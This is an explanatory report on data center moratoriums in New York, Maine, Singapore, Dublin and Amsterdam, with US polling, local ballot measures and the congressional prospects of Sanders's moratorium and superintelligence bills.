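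The pause was still in force in early December. The Department of Public Service had until December 31 to hold a conference on connecting large users to the grid, and until February 12, 2027 to publish proposals. Regulators are considering whether to make data centers pay in advance for grid upgrades and contribute to an insurance pool, which would protect other customers from stranded assets. The state's economic development agency has outlined a framework to help towns negotiate with developers over local hiring, union labor and community funds. Hochul wants the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemptions in 2027.

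State legislators had passed a broader bill, A. 11560, in June. It defines a data center as a facility with peak demand of at least 1 MW, applies renewable energy and labor rules to those of at least 5 MW, and classifies those of at least 20 MW as large. A 45 MW project would fall outside Hochul's order but meet all three of the bill's thresholds. The bill would exempt projects that had started construction, whereas the order's exemptions depend only on permit status. Under New York State Legislature's *A. 11560*, a large data center would have to pay for a public hearing and explain there how it would reduce harm to its neighbors. On December 2, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to the governor and that many upstate residents were urging her to sign it.

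Building unions tried to stop the legislature's moratorium at the last minute. They argued that it would eliminate jobs and keep sending data centers to other states long after it ended, Newsday reported. They could be right about the second point, because a developer who has bought land and signed a power contract in Ohio won't come back when New York's moratorium ends. But after less than five months, there is no good evidence either way.

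### Maine's veto

Maine nearly became the first state to pause new data centers. Its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 MW or more for about 18 months, until November 1, 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026).

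In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay. The paper mill made up about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, and the area lost hundreds of jobs. Mills said the project was under contract, had several permits and would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

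Seven weeks later, the project stalled anyway. Sentinel Data Centers, which was supposed to run the site, told the mill's owner it did not intend to go ahead, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). The owner had said in the spring that a moratorium would cripple the project and that work would begin in July. Neither the town nor the owner gave a reason for Sentinel's decision. The veto removed a legal obstacle, but the promised jobs also depended on a company willing to run the data center.

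In November the owner applied for new permits (Bangor Daily News, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*, 2026). A day later Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*, 2026). An advisory council that Mills created after the veto is due to report to lawmakers in early January 2027. Mills also signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

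The moratorium may have affected construction even though it never became law. A developer dropped plans for a data center of 50 to 200 MW in southern Aroostook County while the bill was moving through the legislature. Bangor Daily News' *Developer scraps idea for southern Aroostook data center* (2026) attributed the decision to the expected ban and inadequate infrastructure. A count of projects before and after a moratorium begins would miss a cancellation like this one, and it would be hard to tell how much the bill contributed to it.

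### Denver and other local halts

Denver's moratorium can last into 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the pause will produce better rules or just move projects to the suburbs.

Many local governments halt data centers in response to a single unpopular project. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents objected to a data center near the city's drinking water wells. The developer had already withdrawn its application. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026.

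In cases like St. Charles, public opposition stops the project, and the moratorium mainly prevents the next one and gives a small planning office time to write rules. That is a sensible use of a short pause, but Sanders's plan has a much larger aim, which is to protect workers across the country.

### Singapore

Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam restricted data centers years before New York did, so there is more to learn from what followed.

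Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. The small island has little room for solar or wind farms, and data centers were using about 7 percent of its electricity by 2020. The government did this through its control of land and permits, without a formal ban, and companies could finish projects already approved.

The pause ended in January 2022, and the government replaced it with a competition for a limited amount of new capacity. Applicants had to show that their sites would be efficient and good for the economy. They also had to meet a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or less, which means that for every 100 watts that reach the computers, cooling and other equipment can use no more than 30. In 2023, officials awarded four winners a total of about 80 MW, a small addition to the more than 1,000 MW already there. In a 2024 plan, the government promised at least 300 MW more.

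Much of the construction went across the border from Singapore to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and several hundred within four years, with much more under construction. Singapore's pause was one reason, but Johor also had cheaper land and electricity, and the boom continued after the pause ended. By 2024 Johor was rejecting some applications, partly out of concern about water and power.

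Singapore got what it wanted from the halt. It kept control of its land and grid, and it could choose the most efficient projects. But the halt didn't reduce the region's total computing capacity by nearly as much as the capacity Singapore refused.

### Dublin

Ireland had a shortage of electricity around Dublin. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to judge each data center application by the site's location and its ability to generate its own power and to cut its use when supplies ran short. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centers in the Dublin area until 2028.

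Companies that already had connection contracts were exempt, and there were many of them. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity kept rising:

| Year | Share of electricity |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 5% |
| 2021 | 14% |
| 2022 | 18% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 22% |

Three years after the halt on new connections, data centers were using a larger share of electricity than ever. Some developers without a grid connection sought gas connections instead, so that they could generate electricity on site. This eased the strain on the grid but did not reduce the impact on the climate.

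In December 2025 the regulator replaced its 2021 policy. New data centers must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. After a six-year transition, they must also meet at least 80 percent of their yearly use with new renewable electricity from Ireland. Unlike many moratoriums, these rules directly address the shortage that caused the halt.

Sanders's bill has no exemption like Dublin's, so it would work faster than the Irish halt but cost much more for companies and builders who had relied on their permits.

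### Amsterdam

Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers in July 2019. The city needed land for housing, and the grid was running out of capacity. Developers who already had permits could continue.

The halt lasted about a year. The two municipalities then allowed data centers only in certain areas and limited their growth. Amsterdam capped growth at about 670 MW up to 2030, and new sites had to meet an efficiency standard of 1.2, stricter than Singapore's 1.3. The city later tightened its policy again.

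Developers could still build elsewhere in the Netherlands, but they met opposition there too. Meta planned a huge data center in Zeewolde, about 30 miles east of Amsterdam, but gave up in 2022 after a political fight over farmland and renewable electricity. It isn't clear that Amsterdam's rules influenced Meta's choice of Zeewolde, since a site that size would never have fitted in the city. In February 2022 the national government stopped new data centers that covered more than 10 hectares and used more than 70 MW, except in two northern areas, and it made the restriction permanent two years later. City planning had become a national issue because each town's refusal made the next town more likely to get the application.

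### Why these cases say little about AI and jobs

A city that halts data centers can use the land for housing, and it can usually set stricter terms when it starts approving them again. The effect on household energy bills is harder to measure, and nobody seems to have compared bills in Singapore, Dublin or Amsterdam with a good estimate of what they would have been without the halt. A comparison for Dublin would also have to account for the jump in gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which raised bills across Europe.

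The cases provide even less evidence about employment. Singapore and Amsterdam ended their first halts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ireland's halt continued through the AI boom, but its data centers kept growing and Irish employers could use AI that ran in other countries. Comparing employment in New York and Texas won't show whether New York's moratorium protects jobs either, because employers in both states can buy the same software at the same price.

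Data centers employ too few people for halts to show up in national job figures. If halts across the country canceled 50 data centers with 100 permanent jobs each, there would be 5,000 fewer jobs, which is less than the normal monthly variation in the national count. Losing construction jobs would make a larger difference, but those workers might follow the projects to Texas.

Local halts have not noticeably slowed AI either. The 80 MW that Singapore awarded in 2023 is about 0.2% of the capacity developers have announced in Texas. A useful test of Sanders's idea would need a halt large enough to make computing power scarcer and more expensive for employers everywhere, and no city, state or country has yet tried one. After such a halt, researchers could check whether the employers who faced the biggest price increases kept more of their staff.

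## What voters and Congress have said

After the November 2026 election, Sanders said that a majority of Americans wanted a moratorium on AI data centers. Some polls support his claim and others don't, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. People can also easily confuse support for a national halt with not wanting a data center nearby or fearing that AI will take jobs, but someone can hold any one of these views without the others.

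### Data centers close to home

Americans' opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply in 2026. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reported that opposition to one within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten people opposed one in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. According to TechRadar, 75 percent of 2,045 registered voters opposed one near their community in a mid-August survey by Embold Research for Heatmap Pro.

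The advisory firm Milltown Partners found much less opposition in May. In its poll, 34 percent of respondents would oppose a data center near their home and 38 percent would support one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The other 28 percent took neither side. Pollsters find less opposition when they make it easy to give a neutral answer than when they press people to choose, which may explain much of the gap between 34 and 75 percent.

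Democrats object to data centers more often than Republicans, but many Republicans object too. In a July poll for Politico, 53 percent of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. A month later, Embold found stronger opposition among Republicans, with opponents outnumbering supporters by 43 percentage points.

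Many people hold these opinions without knowing much about the subject. Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), published by the Pew Research Center in September, reported that many Americans were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) also found that few people said they knew a lot. In the Milltown poll, only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home.

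Experience with data center projects may make voters less favorable to them, though. Climate Power (2026), an environmental advocacy group, found that 39 percent of voters nationwide viewed data centers favorably and 35 percent unfavorably. Among rural voters in counties with disputed projects, 34 percent viewed them favorably and 46 percent unfavorably.

### Do most people want a national halt?

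Support for a halt ranged from 23 to 71 percent in polls reported by Axios, RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026), ARI (2026), OPB (2026) and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*:

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milltown Partners, national | May 10–20 | A moratorium on construction of new data centers | 49% support, 16% oppose |
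| Morning Consult, national | Reported in June | Stop building to reduce electricity demand, or continue and increase supply | 45% stop, 38% continue |
| Morning Consult for ARI, national | July 17–19 | Clear rules, or a moratorium on all new data centers | 57% rules, 23% moratorium |
| DHM, Oregon | Reported in August | Temporarily block construction of AI data centers | 66% support |
| Bowling Green State University, Ohio | October | A temporary ban on new construction | 71% favor |

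The Milltown poll surveyed 6,872 registered voters, the largest known sample size among the polls, according to Particle.news' *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction*. Supporters of a moratorium outnumbered opponents three to one but fell just short of a majority because 35 percent supported neither side or didn't know. Heatmap found majority support for a nationwide halt in a poll by Embold, which also found much opposition to nearby data centers.

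A poll from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, looks like strong evidence against Sanders, but its wording probably made the alternative to a ban look more attractive. Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters which policy they would prefer. The first option was "Clear rules: transparency, community input, and protections against higher bills," which combines three popular ideas. The other was a halt to "all new data centers" with no benefit attached.

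The ARI and Milltown results can both be right, because people may support a policy that isn't their first choice. In the ARI poll, 23 percent of voters chose a moratorium. If only about a third of the others would accept one, about 49 percent would support it when asked about it alone.

Much of the support also seems to depend on what companies do. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that support for statewide moratoriums softened if AI companies promised to pay for the electricity costs they caused and to reduce local environmental harm. On another question in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 42 percent said that data centers brought benefits but needed stronger rules, while 29 percent said that the costs outweighed the benefits and communities should limit construction.

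So Sanders can fairly claim that about half of Americans would support a temporary halt and that few firmly oppose one. He has less evidence of majority support for his own bill. None of the questions in the table mentions that the bill would stop half-finished buildings and upgrades to existing sites, or that it has no end date. A voter who supports a six-month pause might not support one that could last for years.

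### Fear of losing work

Fear of AI job losses was common before most people objected to data centers. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults and found that 71 percent worried about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. In another poll the next month, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Politico's measure of local opposition rose 22 points between January and October 2026.

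Worry about jobs was already high, so it probably doesn't explain most of that rise. Electricity bills are a more likely cause. More than half of Heatmap's respondents said data centers were largely responsible for rising electricity prices, and 67 percent of voters in the Milltown poll were concerned about higher energy bills, according to Particle.news. Data centers probably don't deserve that much of the blame in most states, but voters who think they do will still act on that belief.

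This matters for Sanders because he uses opposition to data centers to support a broader campaign about AI. A retired homeowner who wants to keep her electricity bill down may vote for the same ban as a programmer who fears for his job. If the local utility offers her a rate guarantee, she may lose interest in the ban, while the programmer would still fear for his job.

### The 47 local votes

Voters have shown their anger about data centers in local elections. As of November 13, they had decided 47 local measures about data centers in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. McCauley compiled the count for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections.

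*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, slightly misreported the count when it said that voters in the midterms had helped to pass 46 of 47 restrictions. The 47 measures cover the whole year up to mid-November, and 41 of them were on the ballot on November 3. Some of the 46 were proposals to allow or endorse data centers, and voters rejected those.

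The November 3 measures were spread over ten states, but Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois had seven. These are some of the year's measures:

| Place | What voters did |
|---|---|
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Banned data centers that use more than 25 MW |
| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Banned data centers outright |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Required voter approval for tax districts over $10 million |
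| Another Wisconsin community | Required voter approval for developments over $450 million |
| A Nevada community | Rejected a plan to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley |
| A New Jersey community | Rejected an advisory question in favor of data centers |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers |

Harwood was the exception on November 3. In Port Washington, 66 percent of voters approved the measure in April, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). The measure concerns a method that cities use to finance many kinds of development, so the vote wasn't purely about data centers. Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted in June on California's first permanent data center ban. Early results suggested that it would pass easily, according to *California city on track to pass ballot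 measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

Ballotpedia expected four more measures in December. Two were in Clarksville, Arkansas, where residents had challenged the city's plan to issue as much as $55 billion in bonds for a data center project. The votes could block that financing without banning the data center. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on whether to ban data centers of 25 MW or more.

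### What a local vote can show

These votes are better evidence than polls in one respect, because most of them had consequences. In *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, Byrne (2026) counted 38 measures in September, nine of them advisory. A town that bans data centers may give up property tax revenue, while a person answering a poll risks nothing. Opponents also won in places such as Defiance and Urbana, which are in heavily Republican counties, and this shows that they can attract more than Sanders's usual supporters.

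But the towns that voted are not a fair sample of the country. Citizens' petitions put 31 of Byrne's 38 measures on the ballot, so most of the votes took place where opponents were already organized. Towns that were content with their data centers had little reason to hold a vote. The score of 46 to 1 is therefore much better evidence of opinion in places with a fight over a project than in the rest of the country.

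The question on a local ballot is also different from the one before Congress. If 60 percent of a town votes to ban data centers above 25 MW, some of those voters may want a national halt, while others may be happy for the developer to build in the next county and sell them the same AI services. The vote total doesn't show how many people hold each view. Voters can support a local ban without accepting slower AI or the risk of a national recession.

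The votes show even less about AI and jobs, since none of the measures in the table is about employment. But they are good evidence that members of Congress can support limits on data centers without losing these voters, which may matter most to a politician.

### Support in Congress

Sanders's colleagues have been much more cautious than the towns. In early November 2026, his bill had no Senate cosponsors and the House version had 20. Together with Ocasio-Cortez, those 20 made up less than 5 percent of the House.

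The bill's most useful supporter may be Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On June 24, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her version, he said that Congress should take the "political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium." He spoke at the start of a session on more modest bills to stop electricity customers from paying for data center expansion. Siegel (2026), in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, described him as the most powerful Democrat with authority over energy and the environment to support a moratorium.

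Few members of Congress took up his call. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, called the idea "radioactive" among many members. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, left himself room to change his mind, saying a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment."

The midterms gave supporters a new argument. On November 13, Newsweek reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had called for a moratorium. Hawley had been worried about data centers and electricity rates since at least 2025, so Sanders had little influence on his position. Hawley's call shows that a conservative can support a halt, but he might not accept a bill that also demands union jobs and a public share of AI companies' wealth.

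Four days later, at a Food and Water Watch event outside the Capitol, House Democrats urged passage of the Sanders bill. Times Republican named Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine among the speakers, along with two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. Pingree talked about energy costs, pollution and strain on the grid. Hamawy and Lawrence can cosponsor a new version in January, but McGovern was an original cosponsor, so the event showed less new support than its list of speakers might suggest.

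### Why opponents reject a halt

*Daily on Energy* reported that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed to the ban after the election (Patteson and Merino, 2026). His committee has the House bill and can take no action on it until this Congress ends. Under him, the committee has worked on the narrower question of who pays for data centers' electricity.

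President Trump's case is mainly economic. Cohen (2026) reports in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that he said only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist AI data centers. His implied point about tax revenue is reasonable, but many towns have decided that the money isn't worth the trouble, and calling them backward is unlikely to change their minds. The White House also wants to stay ahead of China, an argument that applies better to a national halt than to a vote in Piqua.

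Some Democrats share the concern about China. In March, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the moratorium approach "idiocy" and said it would let China move faster, according to an article reposted by prorevnews (2026). Warner also has local reasons to oppose a halt, since Virginia has more data centers than any other state.

Other Democrats want to regulate data centers without halting their construction. Khanna, who rejected a moratorium when he appeared with Sanders at Stanford, later introduced a resolution for a data center "bill of rights." Cohen presented it as the main rival to Ocasio-Cortez's bill among Democrats who may run for president in 2028. The resolution can set out principles for later laws, but it cannot by itself stop construction or lower utility bills.

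### Unions on both sides

Unions strongly support Sanders's warning about job losses but give much less support to his proposed ban on new data centers. In April 2026, he held a press conference with the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the two largest teachers' unions. Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, quoted AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, who called a race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous." Shawn Fain of the auto workers compared promises about AI to politicians' past promises about the North American Free Trade Agreement. In the remarks Shapero quoted, none of the union leaders endorsed a halt to construction.

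The AFL-CIO includes both construction unions and unions whose members fear automation. Building unions fought New York's proposed moratorium because electricians and pipefitters can earn good wages for years on data center projects. Members of these unions would lose work immediately under a national halt, which might protect other workers later.

These interests are hard to reconcile because the union jobs that Sanders's bill promises would come only after the halt. The unions can agree more easily on contract rules about automation, which protect office workers without putting electricians out of work.

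### The rival bills

Congress could respond to the anger about electricity without stopping construction. The Ratepayer Protection Act, from Republican Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, was meant to shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers. Democrats blocked it on September 30, according to *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026). Husted was five weeks from an election against Democrat Sherrod Brown, who called him "the face of data centers" and went on to win. Democrats therefore had a political reason not to help him, whatever they thought of the bill.

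The GRID Act, from Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would go further. Developers could still build large data centers, but would have to power them from sources outside the public grid.

A company that wants to build a 100 MW data center would fare differently under each proposal:

| Bill | Could the company build? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | Not until Congress ended the halt | Slow AI until Congress passes protections |
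| Ratepayer Protection Act | Yes | Keep its energy costs off other customers' bills |
| GRID Act | Yes, with its own power supply | Keep its demand off the public grid |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, but not to develop advanced AI during a pause | Keep AI under human control |

The two electricity bills would not directly address job losses. A company that paid its full energy costs could still use the same data center to replace just as many workers. Higher costs might, as a side effect, slow construction a little.

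They could still satisfy many people who now support a moratorium. How well they would protect those people depends on which costs they cover. A law that only made data centers pay for new power lines would not cover most of the added cost in the Texas forecast. Requiring data centers to have a separate power supply would address more of that cost, but those that burn gas would still compete with power plants for fuel and equipment.

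### The December speech

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a different proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the ban would be permanent, while a separate pause on advanced AI would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

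That pause has a clearer end point than the halt on construction, because a regulator could write safety rules without Congress having to solve job losses or share out the industry's wealth. But the regulator would have to decide which systems count as "advanced," and inspectors would have a harder time spotting a secret training run than a building site.

Sanders argued for this bill on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, calling AI "a national emergency." Gioino reported that no vote followed the speech and that the declaration had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

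He still warned about jobs, but he now spoke of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs," a more careful claim than nearly 100 million. His greatest fear was that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He cited warnings from Hinton and another AI pioneer, Yoshua Bengio (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). He also pointed to recent outages in banking and air travel as possible signs of worse to come, although the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

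Sanders admitted that he was not an expert and that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry." He pointed out that a state would shut down a restaurant whose food made people sick. The comparison works better for harm that has already happened than for a risk that experts still dispute, though nobody could undo an extinction.

He also told senators that the local votes on data centers sent "an unmistakable message." The votes were clear about data centers, but a town's ban on buildings above 25 MW isn't evidence of its views on superintelligence. Sanders could have cited stronger evidence from a Politico poll that Giella mentioned, in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That poll still doesn't show that they would support his ban.

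### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will decide what gets a hearing. As chairman of the Senate HELP Committee, Sanders will be able to call AI executives and employers to testify about job losses. But the moratorium and superintelligence bills both went to the Commerce Committee, where the superintelligence bill has not advanced since September. He plans to reintroduce that bill in 2027, and Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals.

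A moratorium may have a better chance of reaching a vote in the House. Pallone is in line to run Energy and Commerce, and McGovern is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for bringing bills to the floor. Both support a halt. But Jeffries will have more say than either over what Democrats bring up for a vote, and he may not want to make members from competitive districts choose between their voters and the construction unions.

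Even if the House passed a moratorium, it would probably fail in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If it passed there too, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A law about electricity costs looks much more likely, since members of both parties have proposed one. It would address voters' most common complaint about data centers, so Sanders would have one less reason for a halt to offer alongside his argument about jobs.
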